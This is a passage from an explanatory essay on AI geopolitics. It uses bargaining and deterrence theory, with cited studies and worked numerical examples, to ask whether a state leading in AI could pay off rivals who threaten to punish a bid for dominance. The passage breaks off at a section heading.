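# Buying off would-be punishers with shared benefits after an AI breakthrough

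## Threats and offers around a bid for AI dominance

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making its consequences look too harmful or its success too unlikely. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it for decades to prevent attacks on one another, and since 2025 researchers have argued over whether it could also stop any one state from using artificial intelligence (AI) to dominate the rest. The worry mostly concerns the United States and China. If one of them seemed about to gain a large enough lead in AI to overpower everyone else, other states might threaten to punish it. But a state with such a lead would probably also be very rich, and it could offer its rivals money, technology or a promise of safety in return for leaving it alone. If everyone can see beforehand that the rivals would accept, their threat is less credible.

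Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence, as AI systems help with research that produces better systems, which then help more. They think the early stages of this loop may already be visible, since AI coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates have fallen swiftly since then and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

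### The order of events

Suppose one state, the leader, is considering a bid for a decisive advantage through AI, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. Before the leader decides whether to bid, a rival state threatens to punish it for doing so. If the leader bids and succeeds, the rival must either accept the new order or retaliate, which might mean anything from cutting off trade to firing whatever nuclear weapons it has left. The leader can make the rival an offer after the bid succeeds and before the rival chooses.

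Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive lead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). A coalition whose technology was about 20 to 30 years ahead routed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a decisive advantage would have to hold against states that do. The advantage would also have to be sustainable indefinitely under the definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries.

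The leader's offer is a side payment, meaning anything of value that one party gives another for accepting an outcome it would otherwise resist. Aschenbrenner mentions the precedent of the United States helping other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. A side payment can also be a security guarantee, which is a promise to protect the rival or not to attack or subjugate it.

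Both the threat and the offer concern what a state will do later, so each works only if the other side believes it. Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe the state will uphold. Game theorists also require that upholding the pledge be rational when the time comes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the invasion of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike. A threat to answer an invasion of American territory is much easier to believe.

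### Sabotage beforehand and punishment afterwards

A state can deter by denial or by punishment, and an offer affects the two very differently. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invader expects to be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the aggressor even if the act succeeds, as with economic sanctions after a conquest. Both are standard examples used in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

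The best-known proposal for deterring a bid relies mainly on denial. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, rivals respond with preventive sabotage when any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They can escalate from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Escalating step by step shows how serious a rival is and gives the leader chances to back down. Hendrycks has named thousands of AIs doing AI research with no humans involved as an example of what should trigger sabotage.

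In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM proposal into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as rival, and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives about a 60% chance that it sabotages American projects badly enough to delay them by six months or more. If it does, he gives another 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates, which are one analyst's judgements, gives roughly a one-in-four chance that all three claims hold and MAIM slows AI development.

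Several critics objected that MAIM lacks what made mutual assured destruction work, above all reliable retaliation and a way to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this is the wrong standard because MAIM is preemption, which they liken to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They write that it "doesn't depend on retaliation" because rivals disrupt a project once they see it as an imminent threat. They also argue that proving who did it matters little, since the risk of sabotage deters either way.

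The reply largely protects MAIM from the problem of later offers. A side payment made after a successful bid gives the rival a reason not to retaliate, but it cannot undo a cyberattack from six months earlier. If that attack worked, there is no victorious leader to make the payment. Later offers therefore weaken threats of punishment but have little effect on sabotage before the bid succeeds, unless a rival is so confident of a good settlement that it no longer thinks sabotage is worth the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect such confidence. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances about the peaceful use of superintelligence.

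MAIM is not pure denial, however. MIRI points out that attacks on assets unrelated to AI amount to punishment, and suspects that the scheme would need them. Developers can restore a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a state that believes it can achieve world dominance, its rival has to threaten something worse. The leading state can then offer the rival benefits in return for not carrying out the punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Neither side can point to an actual attack on an AI project. The buy-off problem matters more for MAIM if sabotage is as limited as MIRI suggests.

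### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough for a bid for dominance to succeed, even against nuclear powers. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the present gap between the United States and China, perhaps a matter of months, is a poor guide to future gaps, because a state that fully automated its AI research might pull away quickly.

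Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and acted. States can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a drone attack on missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving potentially dozens of warheads to retaliate with. The political scientist James Fearon argues this more fully in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that no intelligence, however great, can predict a general who picks his plan by flipping a coin in private. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear devices into the other side's cities.

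In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, doubts that AI will make a sudden leap. He expects it to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute dominance. Validating scientific discoveries and building weapons factories both take years. AI's growing role in building AI counts against his prediction of gradual progress more than against his prediction of uneven progress, because faster software progress does not by itself produce submarine-hunting sensors or missile interceptors.

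Fear of a decisive advantage can shape events even if no one can gain one. Patell and Guest note that governments convinced of the danger might launch a preventive attack to stop an opponent from becoming too strong later. Whether a leader has any reason to buy off its rivals after a breakthrough depends on how much its success changes, and the question doesn't arise at either extreme. If nuclear deterrence survives intact, as Fearon expects, the leader ends up richer and better armed but cannot impose its will on a nuclear power, so it has not gained a decisive advantage. If the leader can disarm its rivals completely, they have no retaliation left to give up.

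*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts that second extreme into a model. It starts from an ordinary nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the destruction that follows if it does not, and I is a cost that the attacker bears either way. When retaliation is nearly certain, π is close to zero and the required prize grows without limit, which is why nuclear deterrence works. In the same model, the race to AGI has no such deterrent, because the first state to get there dominates the second in every domain. The second state ends up with roughly nothing and has no credible second strike that it could give up in exchange for a share of the benefits.

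Delaney's distinction between decisive and overwhelming advantages defines the cases in between. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get its way. With an overwhelming advantage, it also gets its way with negligible losses. A leader whose advantage is decisive but not overwhelming will prevail, but a few surviving warheads could still destroy some of its cities, so it has good reason to offer its rivals something to avoid that.

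### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner comes closest to describing the offer. He writes that once it is clear the United States will win decisively, it should offer a deal to China and its other adversaries. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms. He expects them to negotiate because they will know they cannot win. He also wants the deal to prevent last-ditch attacks on Western AI projects, so his offer comes slightly before the leader's victory is complete. He does not discuss how the prospect of such a deal would affect threats that rivals make earlier.

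Others treat rewards as a useful addition to threats. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists technology-sharing among the inducements that could make peace more attractive than an attack on a rival's AI project, and MIRI sees promise in combining threats with assurances of shared benefits. The argument that an expected reward might weaken the accompanying threat goes further, and no author appears to have set it out in full as it applies to AI. The version here draws on bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide what they would destroy by fighting.

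1. After a successful bid, the rival can still do the leader serious harm by retaliating. This would cost the rival dearly as well, and it would not undo the leader's success.
2. Since retaliation would leave both of them worse off, there is some side payment that the leader would rather make than suffer retaliation and that the rival would rather take than retaliate.
3. The leader would offer such a payment, and the rival would trust it to keep its word once the danger of retaliation had passed.
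4. The rival cannot bind itself in advance to refuse. When the moment comes it compares the offer with retaliation, and it accepts.
5. The leader foresees all this before it decides whether to bid.

If all five hold, a leader weighing a bid expects to pay off its rival rather than suffer the threatened punishment. The payment would be the rival's price of acceptance, which is the smallest amount that leaves the rival no worse off than retaliating, or somewhat more if the rival bargains well. The threat still deters the leader, but only as much as the expected payment does.

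Some writers on AI doubt the trust that this requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power once superintelligence exists. Delaney doubts that a promise the United States made before the breakthrough would bind it afterward, when the usual international pressures no longer apply. Patell and Guest are more hopeful, mainly for cases where rivals are unsure how strong the leader will become or what it wants. If the doubters are right, the rival's threat remains more credible, because a state that expects the leader to cheat has little reason to give up its chance to hit back.

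## How an offer changes the choice to retaliate

After a successful bid, the rival can retaliate or accept the new order, and a side payment makes accepting more attractive. Five quantities determine how large the payment must be. The values below are illustrative and measure each state's gains and losses relative to its position before the bid.

- G = 60 is the leader's gain from the bid.
- H = 80 is the rival's loss from the bid.
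- D = 100 is the damage that retaliation does to the leader.
- c = 20 is what retaliation costs the rival, including any blow the leader strikes in return.
- r = 50 is what retaliation brings the rival, which may be part of its old position back, a reputation for carrying out threats, or revenge.

Without an offer the rival retaliates, because doing nothing would leave it at −80 and retaliating leaves it at −80 − 20 + 50 = −50. The leader drops from 60 to −40. Suppose instead that the leader offers a side payment worth p. The rival ends at −H + p if it accepts and at −H − c + r if it retaliates, so it accepts when

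p ≥ r − c

The right-hand side is the smallest offer the would-be punisher will accept, which is 30 in the example. The leader would offer up to 100 to avoid the damage, so a deal is possible whenever r − c is smaller than D. How the two divide the difference depends on their bargaining strength, but for now we assume the leader offers the minimum.

| What happens | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
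| No bid | 0 | 0 |
| Successful bid, no retaliation, no payment | 60 | −80 |
| Successful bid, then retaliation | −40 | −50 |
| Successful bid, then a payment of 30 | 30 | −50 |

H no longer affects the rival's choice, because the rival has suffered that loss whether or not it retaliates. Economists would call the loss sunk. If the loss from the bid had been 800 instead of 80, the offer needed to buy the rival off would still be 30, as long as r and c stayed the same. A bigger loss may give the rival more to win back or avenge, but that would change the offer only by raising r.

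The smallest offer a rival will accept is therefore much less than the 80 that would fully compensate it. A rival that takes 30 is still 50 worse off than if the leader had never made the bid, but it accepts because retaliating would also leave it at −50.

### When an offer makes a difference

If r is below c, the threat is empty and the leader need not offer anything. With r at 10, retaliation would take the rival from −80 to −90. Nuclear strategists know this problem well. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (2017), a study of the psychology of revenge, points out that a second strike cannot undo the damage of the first. For a victim that weighed only material gains and losses, c would be enormous and r very small. For a related reason, Mazarr finds MAIM's basic threat not credible: neither the United States nor China could strike hard enough without using nuclear weapons.

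Offers also fail when r is very high. With c at 20 and D at 100, they change the outcome only if r is between 20 and 120. Above 120, the rival wants more for holding back than the leader would lose from retaliation.

Between those limits there is room for a deal because retaliation destroys more than it brings in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the same point about war in general. Suppose two people can divide $100 by agreement, or can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon concludes that under very broad conditions there are settlements both sides prefer to war, and that a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach one. Both sides have a reason to settle even when their strength is unequal. According to an essay from IGCC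 (2025), the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, the likely winner of a war should get the better deal, but both sides still avoid the losses from fighting.

In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay add side payments to the standard model of bargaining between states. One state proposes a policy together with a payment, and the other accepts or rejects the package. If payments are impossible, the proposer has to change the policy until the other state is just willing to accept. If payments are possible, the two states agree on the policy with the highest combined value, and what the other state could get by refusing affects only the size of the payment. In their example, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2008 that American cotton subsidies broke trade agreements and unfairly hurt Brazilian exports. The United States kept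 the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a rival's power to retaliate may earn it a payment without limiting the leader's dominance. But the fit is imperfect. In the example, the rival loses 80 from the bid and the leader gains only 60, so reversing the bid would give the highest combined value, with the rival paying the leader to give up its advantage. The model excludes that option by assuming that no one can undo a breakthrough.

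### Why the leader may find the payment cheap

So far, the leader has given up 30 to make an offer worth 30 to the rival, but it could give up much less. If the leader gave up a tenth of a unit for each unit of value to the rival, it would give up 3 to avoid losing 100.

The best-known argument for expecting something like this comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk about the effects of emerging technology, he imagines humanity suddenly having a thousand times its present resources. "Paretotopia" is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, as is the "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In a later essay with the same title, Drexler assumes that the value of wealth is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100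 million to $200 million.

Suppose two states each start with half of the world's resources, and the total then grows by 50%. On a logarithmic scale, a state that keeps its half gains 0.41, and a state that takes 90% of the new total gains 0.99. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the gains are 6.9 and 7.5. Suppose also that grabbing 90% might start a conflict that leaves the state where it began. With 50% growth, the grab is worth trying if the chance of conflict is below 59%, but with thousandfold growth, the chance must be below about 8%.

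Drexler discusses a weakness of this argument in a footnote. On a logarithmic scale, moving from half of the total to 90% is worth 0.59 however rich the world becomes. He replies that people judge gains from their present position, and that most would be far keener to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. That is plausible for most people, though rulers who want power may think differently. The arithmetic shows that a very rich leader has a lot to lose from a conflict, but not that the leader will stop wanting more.

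Abundance can also make the leader's loss from a payment much smaller than the rival's gain. A leader whose economy had grown a hundredfold could give away 1% of it, an amount equal to its whole present economy, and lose only 0.01 on the logarithmic scale. If the rival's economy were still the size of the leader's present one, the payment would double the rival's wealth, a gain of 0.69, or about 70 times the leader's loss. The ratio would be smaller if the rival had grown rich as well.

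The leader can share some benefits while giving up almost nothing, however rich it is. Drexler expects information goods, which one party can use without leaving less for another, to become more important. For example, the leader could share the design of a new medicine and still have it. The leader would be more reluctant to share a technology that the rival could turn into weapons.

An offer might fail if a decisive advantage arrives before the factories and power stations that would make the leader rich. The leader would then have to offer mostly promises of future benefits, which the rival might not believe. Patell and Guest also warn that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after AI-driven growth, so a state that backs a pledge with money could become rich enough to break it and barely notice the fine.

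### Losses that money cannot make good

The second premise assumes that some payment could match whatever the rival would gain by retaliating, which may not hold if the thing in dispute cannot be divided or sold. Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue could in theory make war rational, but he thinks few issues are indivisible by nature, because states can add money or concessions on other matters until each side's share is acceptable. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war that year.

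Fearon argues that the usual obstacle to compromise is domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable. Nationalism has similarly made it harder for modern governments to trade territory as princes once did.

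Compensating a country for lost sovereignty is harder than compensating it for lost territory. Delaney considers protecting sovereignty the highest priority of most countries. Evidence from Ukraine suggests that many people will not give it up whatever they are offered. In a July 2022 survey, 79% of the Ukrainians questioned opposed every option that led to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

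*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) repeats that survey with 2,580 people, interviewed in person between December 2024 and January 2025. Each person chose between pairs of war strategies that differed in deaths, nuclear risk and outcome. In one version of the survey, the strategies involved up to 160,000 military deaths within a year and up to a 45% risk of a Russian nuclear strike. Respondents still categorically rejected a Russian-controlled government. They also still strongly resisted neutrality and giving up territory, but less than in 2022, which suggests that they would accept those concessions, though only in return for a great deal.

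At the end of 2024, 88% of Ukrainians still believed that their country would win, which gave the Ukrainian respondents a reason to fight that a defeated rival might lack. A state facing a decisive advantage cannot expect retaliation to restore its independence. Any sovereignty it has lost for good belongs to H, and sovereignty counts towards r only if retaliating might save it.

But even a small chance of saving its independence could make the rival too expensive to buy off. Suppose the rival values its independence at 1,000 and retaliation has one chance in ten of saving it. This adds 100 to r and raises the price from 30 to 130, more than the leader would pay. The leader could instead promise to let the rival stay independent. If the rival believed the promise, it would gain far more by accepting than by retaliating, and it might not need any money.

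The leader might lose little by making such a promise. Delaney notes that subduing China could divert American resources from explosive economic growth and forfeit gains from trade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns safeguards built into AI chips, discusses guarantees that one state's AI development will not threaten the sovereignty of others, even if the balance of power shifts. The guarantees would especially protect other states' nuclear deterrents. But a leader that kept such a guarantee would give up part of its decisive advantage, because it could no longer impose its will on a nuclear power. A deal is therefore impossible when the leader insists on taking the rival's sovereignty and the rival sees a real chance of saving it by force.

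A deal that suits a country may not suit its ruler. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli measure a ruler's bias by comparing the ruler's share of the gains from war with the ruler's share of what the country has at risk. If neither ruler is biased and both countries can bind themselves to an agreement, some payment will always prevent a war, but no payment will if the bias is strong enough. For example, two equally rich countries might have even chances of winning, with one ruler unbiased and the other having three times as large a share in the gains as in the risks. Under Jackson and Morelli's formula, a payment could then prevent war only if fighting cost each country more than a quarter of what the winner would seize.

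In the example, r and c are therefore the values of the rival's rulers. If rulers in bunkers felt only 5 of the 20 that their country would lose by retaliating, the price would rise from 30 to 45. Rulers who expected to fall after accepting would get little from money paid to their successors, so the leader would have to promise not to remove them. Nuclear retaliation could well end their rule too, which makes such a promise attractive if they believe it. A leader set on regime change can't make that promise and so has much less to offer.

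Rank raises a different difficulty because it depends on what both the leader and the rival have. Suppose the rival values each unit the leader loses as much as half a unit gained for itself. Retaliation, which takes 100 units from the leader, is then worth an extra 50 to the rival. But each unit the leader gives the rival is worth 1.5 to the rival, because the leader also loses that unit. The leader would therefore have to offer (30 + 50) / 1.5, or about 53 units, to prevent retaliation. That amount would be 65 if the rival gave the leader's losses the same weight as its own gains, and it would stay below 100 however much the rival cared about rank.

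The deal is at risk only if the leader also cares about rank. If each state values the other's loss as highly as its own gain, the most the leader will pay is also 65, and neither gains anything by agreeing. If the rivalry is more intense, no payment is acceptable to both. Drexler hopes that vast wealth would reduce competition for status, but admits that the value people place on power over others remains a problem.

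A desire for revenge adds directly to r. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* argues that people seek revenge because they expect to enjoy it, whether or not it deters anyone later, and that others' awareness of this makes nuclear retaliation believable. The desire for revenge can therefore make a threat credible when material interests alone would not. If that desire added 40 to r, it would raise the offer needed to 70, which the leader would still make. A state that struck back in anger before considering an offer would be harder to buy off, and the paper argues that revenge deters best when it involves little deliberation. But the paper is mainly about violent attacks and nuclear first strikes. A laboratory breakthrough that killed no one would probably provoke less rage and leave more time to talk.

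People also turn down offers that seem too one-sided. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* describes laboratory experiments in which one player could offer another a payment to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, the second player should accept a binding offer even if it strongly favours the first. Binding offers did reduce conflict, and they were more equal than the theory predicted, but 30% of the players who received one rejected it. A leader that offered exactly 30 would therefore risk rejection.

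Some people find a deal worse when money is added to it. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students were shown hypothetical peace deals. Every deal involved giving up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some participants saw a deal with an added benefit, such as $1 billion a year for ten years, while others saw one in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

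Offering benefits reduced opposition among participants who opposed a compromise but did not treat the issue as sacred. Those who ruled out a trade however great the benefit, 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students, became angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession worked better than money. When the deal included one from Israel, the odds that students who ruled out a trade would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half.

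A strategic technology can become sacred too. In the University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*, Atran and Ginges cite a 2010 study of Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as a sacred right. They were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included substantial economic aid or relief from sanctions. If a rival's government felt the same way about its AI programme or its independence, a larger payment would make it less willing to accept, and no sum would be enough. An apology or formal recognition as an equal might still help. Ginges and colleagues quote the Hamas leader Ghazi Hamad, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values* rejects the conventional advice to get around such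 values with large material incentives, and argues that understanding them can make a settlement possible. But the experiments tested members of the public, and governments can sometimes accept in private what their citizens would reject.

A leader would find it hard to tell which of these motives was driving its rival. Kennard and colleagues show that a deal can then fail even if every rival has a price. Suppose the leader knows only that the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. An offer of 60 would always succeed, but the leader does slightly better on average by offering 50. It saves 10 in the five cases out of six where the rival accepts, and loses an extra 40 in the sixth, when the rival refuses and retaliates. The leader would therefore accept a one-in-six risk of retaliation that it could have removed by offering 10 more. In *Can money buy peace?* (2025), Kim and Kim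 find that a side payment can also overcome a lack of information by acting as a credible signal. But a payment reveals more about the state that makes it than about the one that receives it, so the leader would still have to guess the rival's price.

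## How a foreseen offer weakens the threat before the bid

A leader that expects to settle with its rival weighs its gain from the bid against the payment it expects to make, not directly against the damage from retaliation. In the running example, the gain is G = 60 and the damage is D = 100. A leader that expected retaliation would foresee a net loss of 40 and would not bid. If it expected to pay 30 and avoid retaliation, it would foresee a net gain of 30 and would bid.

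Game theorists call this backward induction, because they work out the last decision first and then work back to the earlier ones. Here the last decision is the rival's choice to accept the offer or retaliate, and the leader foresees that choice before bidding.

The payment is exactly 30 only if the leader has all the bargaining power. A settlement saves the leader 100, and the rival gives up the 30 it would have gained on balance by retaliating, so the two are 70 better off between them. The rival's bargaining share, b, is the part of that 70 that goes to the rival. The payment is therefore

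p = (r − c) + b(D − r + c)

| Rival's bargaining share | Payment | Leader's result if it bids | Rival's result if the leader bids | Does the leader bid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | −50 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 47.5 | 12.5 | −32.5 | Yes |
| 3/7 | 60 | 0 | −20 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 65 | −5 | −15 | No |
| 1 | 100 | −40 | 20 | No |

The leader is indifferent when the payment equals G. Solving for b gives the threshold:

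b* = (G − r + c) / (D − r + c) = 30/70 = 3/7

A rival that expects to get more than about 43% of the joint saving can still deter this bid, even though everyone knows it would accept payment instead of retaliating. If the rival would get the whole saving, the payment would hurt the leader exactly as much as retaliation, so the expected offer doesn't weaken deterrence.

If no deal were possible, the threat would deter every bid worth less than 100 to the leader. If the leader expects a deal, the threat deters only bids worth less than p. The threshold therefore falls by (1 − b)(D − r + c), which is 70 if the rival has no bargaining power and 35 if it gets half. The prospect of a deal changes the leader's decision only when G lies between p and D. Either way, a bid worth 150 would go ahead and a bid worth 20 would not.

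The same formula can be written as p = (1 − b)(r − c) + bD, which makes the payment a weighted average of the least the rival would accept, r − c, and the damage it can do, D. When b is zero, the payment doesn't depend on D. If r and c stayed the same, a rival that could do 1,000 units of damage instead of 100 would still get only 30, because 30 already makes accepting as good as retaliating. A larger arsenal adds to deterrence only if the rival can use it to bargain for more.

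### Bribes in place of fines

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) analyzes a very similar problem, in which an inspector who catches an offender can either report him or take a bribe. The inspector gains nothing by reporting, so he will accept any bribe above zero, and the offender will pay anything less than the fine. The bribe equals the fine multiplied by the inspector's bargaining power, which is the payment formula with r − c set to zero. If the fine is $10,000 and the two have equal bargaining power, offenders pay $5,000, and the law deters them correspondingly less.

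A leader cannot know before it bids how the later negotiations will go, but it only needs to estimate the average payment. Polinsky and Shavell suggest reading the bargaining share as the chance that the inspector makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand; otherwise the offender makes the only offer. In the AI example, the rival has a three-in-seven chance of making the demand and would ask for 100. Otherwise the leader would offer 30. The average payment is 60, the same as when the two split the saving in those proportions. If the leader thought every share from 0 to 1 equally likely, it would expect to pay 65 and would not bid.

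Bribery can also fail because the person bribed may demand more later. A restaurant owner who pays an inspector to overlook a health violation may face the same threat next week, and if he foresees this he won't pay the first time. A rival that takes the leader's money and keeps its missiles poses the same problem. Polinsky and Shavell mention that the inspector can solve it by handing over the evidence, or by stopping at one bribe to protect his reputation with future offenders. For the rival, handing over the evidence would mean disarming, which would leave it relying entirely on the leader's promises. Reputation would help less here, because a rival facing one dominant power has few other states that would pay for its restraint.

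Some inspectors also weaken deterrence by extorting money from innocent people they threaten to frame. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. A rival could weaken its own threat the same way. Suppose the rival has half the bargaining power, so the leader loses 65 if it bids, but the leader expects to lose 10 through sabotage or pressure even if it holds back. Bidding then adds only 55 to the leader's loss. That is less than the gain of 60, so the leader bids.

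The race to AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is an extreme case. A state that waits can still suffer a catastrophe if its opponent builds an AI that nobody can control. Waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely in this model, so neither state becomes more willing to wait when it expects a worse one.

### Threats that both sides would rather drop

The rival's threat in the example passes a standard test of credibility called subgame perfection. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if, at every point the game could reach, no player could do better by changing course alone. The rival, left to itself, would choose to retaliate because r is greater than c. But the test doesn't cover joint changes, and two players who can talk may agree to change course together if both want to.

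Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, examine what happens to threats when players can renegotiate. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other loses 1. Both players have a reason to cheat if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, they can cooperate under the threat that both will cheat forever once anyone cheats.

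That threat is subgame-perfect, since a player who expects the other to cheat can only lose by cooperating. But carrying it out would give each player 0 a round when both could have 2. After the first offence, one player might suggest that they overlook it and start again, and the other would gain by agreeing. A player who foresees this has little reason to fear being punished for cheating.

Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter test. Any agreement specifies how play will continue after every history, including those in which someone has cheated. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these continuations is better for both players than another. Suppose an agreement specifies mutual cooperation after good behaviour and endless mutual cheating after an offence. It fails the test because both players prefer mutual cooperation to endless cheating.

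Cooperation can pass the test with a different punishment. Suppose that after an offence the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim cheats, and then both return to cooperation. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of 2, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. The offender gets −1 instead of 2. A player who cheats therefore gains 1 in the current round and loses 3 in the next, which is enough to deter anyone who values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. The offender accepts the punishment for the same reason. If it refused to cooperate, it would get 0 instead of −1, but it would face the same punishment a round later.

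More generally, Farrell and Maskin show that patient players can sustain an agreement if each has a suitable punishment for the other. The punishment must leave the offender worse off than keeping the agreement would, whatever the offender does in response, and it must leave the punisher at least as well off as the agreement does. Some games have no such punishment. In others, the second requirement rules out lopsided agreements. For example, if two firms compete on price, a price-fixing deal that maximises their joint profit can last only if each firm gets at least almost a third of that profit. If one firm's share were larger than this allows, it would have to keep earning that much while punishing the other, and the other could easily undercut the prices this would require.

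Retaliation against a successful bid fails the requirement about the punisher. It leaves the rival at −50, compared with 0 if the leader had never bid and −15 if the rival accepts a payment of 65. The original threat may also not have mentioned any payment, a case the weak test does not cover. Farrell and Maskin have a stronger test for such cases. An agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and no other agreement that passes the weak test would ever be better for both players.

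A contest over AI dominance may have only two stages, the bid and the response. Ray (2006) gives a two-stage example in lecture notes. Two players meet twice, and in the first meeting they could cooperate for 4 each, but either could get 5 by cheating. In the second meeting they can settle into a good outcome worth 3 each or a bad one worth 1 each, and neither player would depart from either outcome alone. If they agree to choose the bad outcome after any cheating, a cheat gains 1 and then loses 2, so both cooperate. But if they can talk before the second meeting, they will choose the good outcome whatever has happened. A cheat then gains 1 and loses nothing, so the players can no longer sustain the cooperation worth 4 each.

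Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested this prediction in a laboratory. Pairs of participants played a two-period pricing game. In the first period, each earned 60 if both charged a high price, but a player who slightly undercut the other earned 114. In the second, each earned 120 if both charged a high price and 30 if both charged a low one. A threat to charge the low price could deter undercutting, because a player who undercut would gain 54 in the first period and lose 90 in the second. In theory, letting the players chat between the periods should have removed all cooperation, because they would agree on the high price even after one had undercut the other. But cooperation was more common with this chat than in any other version of the experiment, and it did not decline over time.

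The chat records suggest why. As the theory predicts, players tried to avoid punishing each other and imposed smaller monetary penalties than in the other versions that allowed communication. But those who had been cheated also reproached the cheats, often and at length, and this seems to have worked as a punishment that did little harm to the punisher and that nobody wanted to renegotiate. Governments also care about condemnation, but probably much less when world dominance is at stake than players do in a pricing game. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a wronged party will soften a punishment that also harms itself than that reproach could replace such a punishment.

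### How the prospect of peace can prolong a war

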